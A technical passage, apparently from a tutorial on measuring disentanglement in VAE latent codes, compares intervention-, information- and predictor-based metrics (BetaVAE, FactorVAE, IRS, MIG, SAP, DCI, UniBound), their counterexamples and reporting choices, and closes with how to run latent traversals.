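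Compactness is the disputed property, and the usual counterexample is an angle. A heart rotated by 359° looks almost the same as one rotated by 1°, but a unit that stores the angle in degrees gives them values 358 apart. Two units that store sin θ and cos θ place these angles only 0.035 apart on a circle of radius 1. Both units are needed, since 30° and 150°, for example, have the same sine. The pair is modular because both units respond only to rotation. It represents the angle better than the single unit does, but it is less compact.

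Ridgeway and Mozer therefore leave compactness out of their definition of disentanglement. They add that forcing a network to find the smallest code may make training harder, whereas redundant units give it many equally good solutions. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the metrics, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) also put modularity first, because many factors that people care about combine several properties. A light source, for example, has a position, a direction, a colour, a size and an intensity, and nobody should expect one unit to encode them all. Several popular metrics nevertheless measure compactness, so they give the sine-and-cosine code a low score.

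If a code represents every factor and has exactly as many units as factors, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness, because no unit is left over to encode a factor that another unit already encodes. The reverse doesn't hold, since one unit could encode two factors while another encodes none.

### Three families of metrics

Carbonneau and colleagues sort the metrics by how they work. Intervention-based metrics compare the codes of images that agree on some factors and differ on others. Predictor-based metrics train models to predict the factors from the units, then assess the models' accuracy or which units they rely on. Information-based metrics estimate the mutual information between each unit and each factor.

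| Score | Family | Property it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Intervention | Modularity |
| FactorVAE | Intervention | Modularity |
| Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) | Intervention | Modularity |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | Information | Compactness |
| Modularity score | Information | Modularity |
| Separated attribute predictability (SAP) | Predictor | Compactness |
| DCI | Predictor | A separate score for each property |

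Locatello and colleagues group the scores differently. Most scores that don't use interventions start from a matrix with a number for every unit and factor, then aggregate it into a single score. The matrix and the aggregation method can be chosen independently, so two scores can disagree because of either.

Here, "intervention" means choosing input images in which a factor has a fixed value. The experimenter does not alter the code that the encoder computes from them. None of the scores in the table use the decoder, so replacing it with an untrained one would not change them.

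People sometimes draw conclusions about the decoder from such scores. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) describes IRS as measuring whether changing one factor moves only its own unit, and infers that modifying the unit will then change only that factor in a generated image. This inference needs a further assumption about the decoder, because a spare unit that copies x but has no weight in the decoder would get a perfect IRS, and moving it would leave the image unchanged.

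### Intervention-based scores

**BetaVAE.** Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced this score together with the β-VAE. The experimenter picks a factor k at random, say shape, and draws L pairs of images that agree on shape and vary at random in everything else. The encoder computes a code for every image, and the absolute differences within the pairs, averaged over all L pairs, make one vector:

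v = (1/L) Σ |z⁽¹⁾ − z⁽²⁾|.

If a unit encodes only shape, its entry in v is close to zero whenever shape is the fixed factor. Repeating the procedure many times, with a new k each time, gives a training set of vectors. A linear classifier is trained on them to predict k from v, and the score is its accuracy on fresh examples. Locatello and colleagues averaged over 64 pairs for each vector and used logistic regression with 10,000 training vectors and 5,000 test vectors. Guessing among K factors scores 1/K, so a score of 0.2 is chance level on dSprites, which has five factors.

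**FactorVAE.** Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, objected that the result depends on how one trains the linear classifier. When they varied the number of training steps, the score kept rising. They also pointed out that a linear classifier can combine several units to identify a factor, and that it can reach 100% when the code has missed a factor altogether. Their replacement uses a classifier with nothing to tune:

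1. Drop the units that have collapsed to the prior, and divide each remaining unit by its standard deviation over the data set.
2. Pick a factor k, fix it at a random value, and draw L images in which the other factors vary.
3. Find the unit d whose rescaled values vary least across these images. The pair (d, k) is one vote.
4. Collect many votes and count V_dk, the number of times that unit d varied least while factor k was fixed.
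5. Assign each unit to the factor it received most votes for, C(d) = argmaxₖ V_dk. The score is the share of fresh votes for which C(d) = k.

Kim and Mnih used 800 votes with 100 images per vote, which took a few seconds. Their run of the BetaVAE score took about half an hour.

The sum-and-difference code fails this test, as it should. If we fix x, u₁ and u₂ vary only through y, and they vary equally. The same happens if we fix y. The votes therefore don't show which factor was fixed, and the score is 50%, which is chance for two factors.

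Ridgeway and Mozer say this score measures both compactness and modularity, while Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, class it as a measure of modularity alone. The voting rule supports the second view. If two units both encode x, a vote for either one points to x, so the duplication doesn't lower the score.

**IRS.** The Interventional Robustness Score, from *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018), measures how far a unit moves when factors other than its own change. The experimenter fixes the unit's target factor at a value a, lets the others vary, and records the unit's average, μ(a). Then they fix the other factors too, at values b, and record the new average, μ(a, b). The largest distance between the two averages, over all choices of b, is the worst disturbance that the other factors can cause. The score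 compares this disturbance, averaged over a, with M, the largest distance from the unit's overall average that any setting of all the factors produces:

IRS = 1 − Eₐ[max_b |μ(a, b) − μ(a)|] / M.

Suppose x and y are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. If a unit equals x, changing y has no effect on it, so its score is 1. If a unit equals x + y and its target is x, then μ(a) = a, and moving y to either extreme shifts the unit by 1 from μ(a). The unit's largest possible value is M = 2, so its score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

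The definition uses interventions because selecting images by one factor can also change the mix of other factors. This doesn't happen in dSprites, where the images with a given shape have the same mix of sizes and positions as the rest. But in photographs of fruit, colour depends on the type of fruit, so selecting the yellow images also selects a lot of bananas, and a unit for fruit type would seem to respond to colour. An intervention would set the colour without changing the mix of fruit, but that requires images of unusual combinations, such as blue bananas, or a way to correct for their absence.

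### Information-based scores

These scores usually estimate mutual information from a histogram. The experimenter divides the range of each unit into bins, often 20 of equal width, and counts how often each bin occurs together with each value of a factor:

I(F; U) = Σ P(f, b) log₂ [P(f, b) / (P(f) P(b))],

where the sum runs over the factor's values f and the unit's bins b.

**MIG.** The mutual information gap comes from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*. For each factor, take the unit that carries most information about it and the unit that carries second most. The score is the difference, as a share of the factor's entropy, averaged over the factors:

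MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(Fₖ; best unit) − I(Fₖ; second-best unit)] / H(Fₖ).

Dividing by the entropy puts factors with few values, such as shape, on the same scale as factors with many, such as horizontal position. A factor can score low because a second unit carries nearly as much information about it as the most informative unit, or because no unit carries much. Only the first case is a lack of compactness, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

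**Modularity score.** Ridgeway and Mozer start from the same matrix but read it unit by unit. Let m_f be the mutual information between a unit and factor f, and let f* be the factor for which it is largest. The unit's score is

1 − Σ m_f² / [(K − 1) m_f*²],

where the sum runs over all the factors except f*. It is 1 if the unit carries information about a single factor and 0 if it carries the same amount about every factor. The score for the code is the plain average over units.

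Because each unit's largest value is the yardstick for the others, the absolute amount of information drops out. A unit with a thousandth of a bit about shape and nothing about the other factors scores a perfect 1. Ridgeway and Mozer note that their score doesn't show whether the code represents every factor, so they report explicitness beside it. The two can move in opposite directions. When they raised β in β-VAEs trained on pictures of video-game characters, modularity improved and explicitness got worse. (The score also has a high chance level, which is why *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) left it out of its main ranking of models.)

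### Predictor-based scores

**SAP.** Separated attribute predictability, from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), takes the same kind of gap as MIG but fills the matrix with the results of single-unit probes. For a continuous factor, the entry is the R² of a linear regression that predicts the factor from one unit. For a categorical factor, it is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only that unit. Then

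SAP = (1/K) Σₖ [best entry for factor k − second-best entry for factor k].

R² measures only linear relationships, so it can miss information that a histogram would show. Suppose a unit equals x², and x takes 32 positions spread evenly around zero. The unit loses only the sign of x, so it carries 4 of the 5 bits of information in x, but its R² with x is zero.

The paper that introduced SAP warns that a low score doesn't rule out good disentanglement, since two strongly correlated units may both encode one factor and nothing else. It suggests grouping such units and computing the gap between groups, which makes SAP a more lenient measure of compactness.

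**DCI.** Eastwood and Williams train a predictor for each factor on all the units and measure how much it relies on each one. With a lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, the importance R_ij of unit i for factor j is the size of the unit's weight. With decision trees, R_ij measures how much splitting the data on unit i improves the prediction.

To score modularity, which they call disentanglement, divide each unit's importances by their sum, so that p_ij is the share of unit i's importance that belongs to factor j. The unit's score is one minus the entropy of these shares, with logarithms to the base K so that the entropy is at most 1:

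Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ p_ij log_K p_ij.

The code's score is a weighted average of the unit scores, D = Σ ρᵢDᵢ, where ρᵢ is unit i's share of the total importance in the matrix. An unused unit has a weight near zero, so it hardly affects the score.

To score compactness, or completeness in their terms, divide each factor's importances by their sum instead. If q_ij is the share of factor j's importance that falls on unit i, and the code has d units, then

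Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ q_ij log_d q_ij,

and the score for the code is the average over factors.

**Explicitness.** The third part of DCI, informativeness, is the prediction error of the same models. Carbonneau and colleagues convert the mean squared error (MSE) to a score of 1 − 6 × MSE. Two independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6, so random guessing scores about 0. Ridgeway and Mozer instead train a logistic regression for each value of each factor and average the AUROCs. Both measures are ordinary probes on the whole code, so the same baselines and controls apply, though papers that report disentanglement scores seldom mention them.

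### One matrix, four scores

Let A and B be binary factors worth one bit each, and suppose a code of three units has these mutual informations, in bits:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

MIG uses the gap between the top two values in each factor's column. For A, these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.8. For B, the top two are tied, so the gap is 0. Each gap is divided by the factor's entropy, which is 1 for both, so MIG is the mean of the gaps, (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.40.

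We compute the modularity score row by row. Units 1 and 3 each carry information about a single factor and score 1. Unit 2 scores 1 − 0.1²/0.5² = 0.96. The average is 0.987.

A real DCI score needs importances from a trained predictor, but we can put the mutual informations into its formulas, a combination that Locatello and colleagues also tried. Units 1 and 3 again score 1. Unit 2 has shares of 1/6 and 5/6, whose entropy is 0.65, so it scores 0.35. The matrix adds up to 2.0, of which the units hold 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, so their weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The disentanglement score is therefore

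0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.805.

For DCI completeness, A has shares of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Their base-3 entropy is 0.296, so A scores 1 − 0.296 = 0.704. B has shares of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.631, so it scores 0.369. The average is 0.537.

So the same matrix scores 0.40, 0.987, 0.805 or 0.537, depending on the metric. The scores differ mainly because B is split over two units. This lowers MIG and completeness, which are calculated factor by factor, but not the other two, which are calculated unit by unit. Within each pair, the metrics differ in how they treat a partial failure. B scores zero on MIG because its top two units are tied, but above zero on completeness because the third unit contains none of B. The small amount of A in unit 2 lowers that unit's modularity score by only 4%, because squaring shrinks small numbers, but lowers its DCI score by 65%, because entropy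 rises steeply as soon as a second share appears.

Researchers have proposed other scores to cover what these metrics miss. MIG-sup applies MIG's idea to the rows. The gaps are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.60. DCIMIG takes the same row gaps, keeps the largest for each factor (0.9 for A and 0.5 for B) and divides their sum by the total entropy, which gives 0.70. Julka and colleagues' own metric, EDI, adds up the units that share a factor, so it does not penalise B for being split between units. If the three units together determine A and B completely, EDI's modularity score for this matrix is 0.90.

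Only the last of these numbers depends on how much information the whole code carries about B. Suppose units 2 and 3 each show the value of B for a random half of the images and are blank for the rest. If they are blank on the same images, together they carry half a bit. If unit 3 is blank exactly where unit 2 isn't, they carry the full bit. The matrix entries for B are the same in both cases, and only a probe on the whole code or an estimate of the joint information would show the difference.

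Trained models also produce spreads this wide. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders whose decoders build an image by removing noise step by step. On Shapes3D, a set of generated scenes with six factors, their full method averaged 0.991 on FactorVAE, 0.926 on DCI disentanglement and 0.353 on MIG over ten training runs. We would expect these scores if most units responded to one factor and several factors were each encoded by more than one unit. The scores would also fit a code in which, for some factors, even the best unit carries only part of the information. Deciding between these explanations would require the mutual information between each factor and the individual units.

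### Choices to report with a score

The same metric can give different scores depending on choices its name doesn't specify. A reader needs to know at least the following ones before comparing a score with another paper's.

*Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) used 20 bins to compute MIG on dSprites and 50 on another data set. Using too few bins loses information. If a unit encodes the 32 horizontal positions of dSprites perfectly, sorting its values into 20 equal bins merges some neighbouring positions and leaves 4.25 of the 5 bits. The MIG score for that factor can then be at most 0.85, unless the experimenter also computes the factor's entropy from 20 bins, as Locatello and colleagues describe doing.

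Too many bins create information that isn't there. Even if a unit is unrelated to a factor, chance differences between the bins make the estimate positive, by roughly

(number of factor values − 1)(number of bins − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

for N images. For horizontal position, 20 bins and 10,000 images, this is 0.04 bits. With 200 bins, or with only 1,000 images, it is over 0.4. Carbonneau and colleagues describe the effect the other way round, with the highest estimate for a single bin, but their own formula gives zero in that case.

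**Classifier.** Carbonneau and colleagues describe SAP with a decision tree for categorical factors, while Locatello and colleagues used a linear support vector machine for all factors. Researchers have computed DCI with lassos, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which can assign importance quite differently. If two units are identical, for example, a lasso tends to rely on one and ignore the other, so the code looks more compact than it is.

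**Sample size.** In simulations by Carbonneau and colleagues, 10,000 examples were enough to bring the FactorVAE metric and the random-forest version of DCI within about 0.03 of their values on a much larger sample. A difference of 0.02 between two models' scores could therefore be noise. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend running each metric several times on the same code and reporting the standard deviation, along with a score for each factor and the average.

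**Mean or sampled code.** The original MIG includes the noise a VAE adds to its code, while Locatello and colleagues used the posterior means for all their metrics. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computed MIG both ways and found lower values with the noise included. MIG on the sampled code measures how much information gets through the noise. When the means are used, equal-width bins stretch to fit each unit's range, so a unit whose mean moves by only a thousandth can seem highly informative, even though the noise swamps that movement before it reaches the decoder in training.

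**Units and thresholds.** Adding an empty fourth unit to the worked example raises DCI completeness from 0.54 to 0.63, because it changes the base of the logarithm, while MIG stays at 0.40. For the FactorVAE metric, the experimenter must also choose which units count as collapsed. Locatello and colleagues drop units with a variance below 0.05. Rasal and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.05, which is a variance of 0.0025, so a unit with a variance of 0.01 would be dropped under the first rule but kept under the second.

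Julka and colleagues print the formula for the modularity score without the square in the numerator, presumably by mistake. With that version, unit 2 in the example would score 0.6 instead of 0.96, and the whole code would score 0.87 instead of 0.99.

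## Noticing when a disentanglement score misleads

A score can mislead even when a paper reports all these choices. Some codes score high although their units mix several factors, and others score low for reasons unrelated to mixing. Most of the known cases come from codes that researchers built by hand so that they would know what each unit held, and the simplest is a rotated code.

### Rotating a code and undoing it in the decoder

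Suppose a VAE has one unit for horizontal position and one for vertical position, and that z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution across the data set. We turn the code by 45 degrees,

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

and put the opposite turn in front of the decoder. This is the sum-and-difference code again, rescaled.

The decoder receives the same numbers as before, so its images don't change. A linear probe on the whole code does equally well, because any weighted sum of the old units is also a weighted sum of the new ones. The distribution of codes also stays the same, since rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of two independent standard normals. But half of each unit's variance now comes from each position. Each unit therefore has an R² of 0.5 with each position, and SAP, the gap in R² between the best and second-best units, falls from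 1 to 0. After a turn of θ degrees, the two R² values are cos²θ and sin²θ, so SAP is cos 2θ, which is 0.87 at 15 degrees and 0.5 at 30.

The new units are also as independent of each other as the old ones, so independence between units is not evidence that each unit encodes a different factor.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for any prior with independent units, the units can be mixed without changing their distribution. For two independent units that are uniform between 0 and 1, the construction first replaces each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. It then rotates the pair and replaces each rotated value with its percentile. The new units are again independent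 and uniform, but each depends on both old ones. Almost any rotation angle works, so there are infinitely many such codes.

Suppose two programs draw hearts. The first picks z₁ and z₂ and draws a heart at that position. The second picks u₁ and u₂, undoes the turn and then draws. They produce the same images equally often, so training on the images alone can't reveal which program made them. If the learned code has one unit per factor of the first program, its units mix the factors of the second.

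Under the theorem, the two programs are equally good candidates, although most people would find the second contrived. A training method can have a built-in preference, called an inductive bias. For example, the encoder of a VAE usually adds independent noise to each unit. If the decoder needs horizontal position more precisely than vertical position, the best noise for the rotated code is correlated between units, and the encoder can't produce it. The training objective then favours the unrotated code, even though the images fit both codes equally well. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning one factor per unit without labels requires such biases, and that they have to suit the data.

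A little extra information about the images can also help distinguish the original code from the rotated one. For example, it helps to know that two images differ in only one factor. If that factor is horizontal position, the images differ in one unit of the original code but in both units of the rotated one. Locatello and colleagues suggest several sources of such information, including images grouped by a shared property and the order of frames in a video.

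### Random seeds and disagreement between metrics

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They compared six variants of the VAE, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 1,800 models per data set. All the models had ten units and the same architecture. The 2020 version of the study added an eighth data set, of robot arm images, which brought the total to over 14,000 models.

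The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. So two runs that differ only in seed can score as far apart as two different methods, and a paper that reports one run of each method may be comparing seeds. Finding the good runs required labels, because unsupervised measures such as reconstruction error showed no consistent relation to the scores.

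Locatello and colleagues also tested whether settings chosen using one metric would do well on another. They picked the best variant and penalty strength for one seed, trained with a different seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. On the same metric and data set, the chosen settings did at least as well 82% of the time. This fell to 62% with a different metric on the same data, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when both changed.

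Most metrics ranked the models similarly on dSprites and on two of its variants, one with coloured shapes and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background. The rankings were only mildly similar on the other data sets. Modularity was the main exception on every data set, and IRS also agreed poorly with the other metrics.

MIG and DCI disentanglement were among the pairs of metrics that agreed most, even though MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity. When Locatello and colleagues computed both from the same factor-by-unit matrix, they agreed less, and MIG moved closer to SAP and DCI completeness. Part of the original agreement therefore came from how each metric estimates its matrix. Another part came from the models, because most of the trained codes either gave a factor its own unit or mixed many factors across many units, and modularity and compactness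 go together in both cases.

Two disentanglement metrics can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. Two models trained on Shapes3D looked about equally disentangled when Locatello and colleagues varied the models' units and decoded the results. The first model scored higher on MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the second scored higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77), so a researcher could report either as the better model by choosing the metric.

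### One unit chosen for two factors

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives an example with equal numbers of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles. Unit 1 is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 with equal probability for the other two kinds. It predicts colour and shape each with 75% accuracy. Unit 2 is noise. MIG and SAP find the best unit for each factor separately, so they pick unit 1 for both.

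Now let unit 2 predict shape with 70% accuracy. Mahon and colleagues regard this code as better, because unit 1 could specialise in colour and unit 2 in shape. But unit 1 still predicts shape best, and its lead has shrunk, so MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13 and SAP from 0.25 to 0.15.

I would not call this fall an error, since both are compactness scores and shape does now sit in two units instead of one.

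DCI measures the two effects separately. With mutual information as the importance measure, its disentanglement score rises from 0 to 0.24 and its completeness score falls from 1 to 0.52. Reading a lower MIG as a sign of more mixing would therefore be a mistake.

The proposed remedy is to assign a different unit to each factor, choosing all the units together to maximise the total mutual information. This matters for trained models too. In one VAE trained on Shapes3D, the same unit was the most informative about both the object's size and its colour.

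Mahon and colleagues then score the assigned units in two ways. Single-neuron classification sorts a unit's values into bins, matches the bins to the values of its factor, and counts how often the match is right. If that accuracy is a and chance agreement is r, the score is

(a − r)/(1 − r),

or zero if this is negative. In the example, colour scores 0.5 and shape 0, for an average of 0.25. The improved unit 2 raises the average to 0.45.

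The other score, neuron knockout, detects information that no single unit carries. Suppose unit 1 equals a binary factor A, and A is also the exclusive or (XOR) of units 2 and 3, so A is 1 exactly when they differ. As with the squares and hearts earlier, neither unit 2 nor unit 3 alone gives any information about A, so the MIG for A is a perfect 1, but together they hold a second complete copy of it. To compute the knockout score, the experimenter trains a small neural network to predict the factor from all the units, trains another without the assigned unit, and subtracts the second accuracy from the first. Here both accuracies are 100%, so the score is 0.

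On Shapes3D, a β-VAE averaged 20% on single-neuron classification, while a network given all its units predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy. Removing the assigned unit lowered that accuracy by only 8 percentage points. On dSprites, the single-neuron score was 25%, the accuracy with all units was 89%, and the drop after removal was 40 points. The drops are more informative than the single-neuron scores, because a low score can also result from binning. If a unit encodes 32 positions in the right order but with uneven spacing, its value will often fall in a neighbouring bin.

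Mahon and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict a classifier's accuracy at recognising, from the code, one combination of shape and size left out of training. Across six methods and three data sets, accuracy correlated at 0.85 with single-neuron classification, 0.72 with knockout, 0.57 with MIG and 0.31 with SAP. On two of the data sets, however, accuracy on the full combination was almost always at chance, so the pooled correlations partly reflect differences between data sets. On Shapes3D alone, the correlations were 0.85 for single-neuron classification, 0.82 for DCI completeness and 0.80 for MIG, which are too close to separate with only six methods.

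### Two basic requirements

A metric should give a high score to every code that has the property it measures, and a low score to every code that lacks it. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, tested five metrics against these requirements by looking for counterexamples, and found that BetaVAE, FactorVAE, DCI and SAP failed both.

One counterexample for the BetaVAE score has three factors and three units, and each unit copies one of two factors at random. Fixing a factor makes two of the units vary less and does not affect the third. The unaffected unit is different for each factor, so a linear classifier can identify the fixed factor. The classifier's accuracy, which is the BetaVAE score, was 99.7%, even though every unit mixes two factors.

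For FactorVAE they used weighted sums of three independent normal factors:

c₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃
c₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃
c₃ = 0.4z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.6z₃

All the units are thoroughly mixed, but the FactorVAE score is 1. When the experimenter fixes z₁, the first unit keeps 62% of its variance and the others keep about 76%, so the first unit gets every vote. The metric depends only on which unit varies least, not on by how much. SAP, calculated from the same weights, is 0.14. FactorVAE has the same weakness on our rotated code. At any angle below 45 degrees the right unit still varies least, so the score stays at 1 with enough images per vote. At exactly 45 degrees it drops to 0.5.

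SAP fails for a different reason. It relies on linear regression, so it can be low even when each unit encodes a single factor. If each unit is the 15th power of its own factor, SAP is only 0.32. It can also be high when a unit mixes factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues report a SAP of 0.98 for a code in which two units equal the two factors and a third is z₁²⁵ + z₂²⁵. The R² formula gives about 0.90, which is still far too high to reveal the third unit.

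The cases against DCI are weaker. In one, each of 11 units has 80% of its importance for its own factor and 2% for each of the others, and DCI disentanglement is 0.6. Whether that is too low depends on how heavily the score should penalize the 20% of importance that goes to other factors. In the other, a code scores 0.957 although one of its two units has very little importance for either factor. That example needs importances that add up to 1.01 for one factor and 0.09 for the other, but common tree-based versions of DCI make them add up to 1 for every factor.

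MIG met both requirements, but Sepliarskaia and colleagues judged it only on compactness. If a code contains the earlier unit that stores 2A + B for two binary factors, and its other units are noise, its MIG is 1, but its DCI disentanglement, with mutual information as the importance measure, is 0.

### Codes with known faults

*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) computes codes directly from three factors with 11 values each, without using a network. The table shows the paper's results for six of these codes. Brackets give the value under the metric's usual definition where the published figure differs.

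| Code | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of all three factors | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Duplication: factors 1 and 2 twice, factor 3 three times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Misalignment: factors in a different order | 1.00 | 0.00 (1.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redundancy: factor 1 also stored with its sign reversed | 1.00 | 0.33 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.67) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
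| Each factor squared | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant code | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The bracketed differences are large enough to change the conclusion. The published FactorVAE figures are consistent with a version that skips the voting step and counts an answer as right only when the unit's index equals the factor's index. Reordering the units is then enough to take the score from 1 to 0. The published MIG figures are consistent with computing the gap for each unit instead of each factor, which hides duplicate units.

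Rotation is the only fault in the table that mixes factors within a unit, and the BetaVAE metric barely detects it. Zhang and Sugiyama also count duplication and misalignment as failures of modularity, because they assign each factor to a group of units beforehand. Under the unit-by-unit definition, the duplicated and misaligned codes are perfectly modular, so their DCI disentanglement of 1.00 is correct. Duplication does reduce compactness, which lowers DCI completeness to 0.59.

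### Noise and curved relations

The MIG of 0.88 for squared factors also results from too few bins. Squaring moves the three smallest values to 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which all fall into the first of 20 bins.

Carbonneau and colleagues also generated codes without a network so that they could vary noise and nonlinearity separately from mixing. They argue that noise should lower an explicitness score but leave modularity and compactness scores mostly unchanged, and that a score should fall in proportion to the damage to the code. They consider the worst case to be a score that changes in a single step, as the FactorVAE score does on our rotated code.

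Gap scores such as SAP can fall because a code is noisy, even if each unit responds to only one factor. If each unit of a two-unit code holds one factor, adding noise with the same variance as that factor halves the unit's R² and lowers SAP to 0.5. Rotating the noiseless code by 30 degrees also gives 0.5. A linear probe on the whole code distinguishes the two cases, because its R² is 0.5 for the noisy code and 1 for the rotated one. Unlabelled factors have the same effect as noise if they influence the units.

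Whether a disentanglement metric should penalise nonlinear relations between factors and units depends on the purpose of the code. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend penalising them only when the application expects linear relations. A slider that makes an object larger, for example, needs a unit that rises with size, but not necessarily linearly. For categories such as shape, even the order of the values along the unit has no meaning.

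### Information shared with a group of units

MIG compares the best unit for a factor with only one other unit, so it can miss a copy that is spread over several. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, study this by splitting what the code carries about a factor into four parts:

I(F; Z) = unique to the chosen unit + unique to the other units + redundant + complementary.

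Redundant information is available both from the chosen unit and from the others. Complementary information appears only when we combine them, as with XOR. Researchers don't agree on how to define the four parts exactly, but ordinary mutual informations give upper and lower limits that hold under any of the proposed definitions. Tokui and Sato turn the lower limit on the unique part into a score, UniBound:

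UniBound = (1/K) Σₖ max over units of [I(Fₖ; unit) − I(Fₖ; all other units)]₊ / H(Fₖ),

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

One test added a rotated copy to a clean code. The clean code had five units, each equal to one normally distributed factor plus a little noise. The copy added five units that each mixed all five factors, with 36% of the signal from one factor and 16% from each of the other four. As the copy grew stronger relative to its own noise, MIG fell from 1.63 to 1.47, while UniBound fell from 1.63 to 0. (Both can exceed 1 because the factors are continuous.) MIG subtracts only the information that a single mixed unit carries about the factor, although the five together carry nearly all of it.

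Adding such a copy to the codes of trained VAEs had the same effect. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores did not change, MIG fell slightly and UniBound fell sharply. Without an added copy, models trained with the FactorVAE method on dSprites had a higher MIG than β-VAEs but a low UniBound, so the FactorVAE models seem to have stored factors redundantly across several units. Another variant kept position and size in separate units but encoded rotation in a complementary way.

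UniBound is a strict test of compactness, so a low value doesn't show that any unit encodes more than one factor. If two units both equal a factor x and carry nothing else, UniBound for x is 0 even though the code is perfectly modular.

### Checks on a score

Disentanglement scores separate clean codes from badly mixed ones. Locatello and colleagues found that repeated measurements ranked models consistently when each measurement used 10,000 images, but much less consistently with 100. Small differences in score and comparisons between different metrics need more care.

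Plotting the factor-by-unit matrix shows most of the faults described in this section. A unit that serves two factors has two large entries in its row, and a duplicated factor has two in its column. Locatello and colleagues also draw the matrix as a network, in which the thickness of the line between a factor and a unit represents their entry. They remove the lines from thinnest to thickest and record when groups of factors become disconnected. The factors that stay connected through a shared unit longest are the most entangled. Plotting both a mutual-information matrix and one from a trained predictor is useful because the two sometimes differ in which factors appear most entangled.

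If a paper has room for only a few numbers, Locatello and colleagues recommend DCI, ideally calculated from both matrices. Neuron knockout or UniBound adds a check for copies spread over several units. All of these scores should be calculated on models trained with several different seeds.

A rotated copy of the code is a useful control, much as random labels are for a probe. The experimenter drops the collapsed units, rescales the others to equal variance, multiplies the code by a random rotation matrix and computes every score again. An unpenalised linear probe should do exactly as well as before, so any drop in a disentanglement score comes from the change of units. Repeating this with many rotations gives the range of scores for codes with the same information but arbitrary units. If the original code scores well above that range, this is evidence that its units line up with the factors.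 Some metrics give rotated codes scores so close to the maximum that the original code cannot score much higher. After a 30-degree rotation, our two-unit code has a modularity score of 0.96, compared with a SAP of 0.5.

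## Changing one unit and decoding the result: latent traversals

A latent traversal can show whether the decoder uses a unit. The experimenter moves the unit through a range of values, holds the others fixed, decodes each step and looks at what changes in the output. The disentanglement scores in the last two sections can't show this because they leave the decoder out.

### How to run a traversal

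Take a VAE with five units trained on dSprites, and an image of a heart.

1. Encode the image and use the posterior mean as the starting code, say (0.3, −1.1, 0.8, 0.0, 1.6).
2. Choose a unit and a list of values for it, for example −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for the second unit.
3. Make one copy of the code for each value. The copies differ only in the second unit.
4. Decode the copies and lay the images out in a row.
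5. Note what changes along the row and what stays the same, then repeat with other units and other starting images.

If the heart moves from left to right and nothing else changes, the decoder uses the second unit for horizontal position, at least near this code. With a rotated code, the heart would move diagonally. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a participant noticed that two units of a real VAE were "moving the object in the diagonal way".

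### Where to start and how far to go

The starting code can be the encoding of a real input or a random draw from the prior. With a real input, the units that stay fixed have values that occur together in the data. A draw from the prior shows how the decoder behaves when the model generates new images, but it may combine values that no real input produces.

The range is harder to choose. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) describe three options in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*: one fixed interval for every input, an interval of fixed width around each input's posterior mean, and an interval whose width is a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. They found the fixed interval less effective, because the unit's usual values for an input may lie far from zero. They used all three in their experiments.

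| Data | Range of the sweep |
|---|---|
| Simulated tables | Posterior mean ± 15 posterior standard deviations |
| Tables of wines, football matches and gene activity | Posterior mean ± 5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −2 to 2 |
| Photographs of faces (CelebA) | Posterior mean ± 1 |
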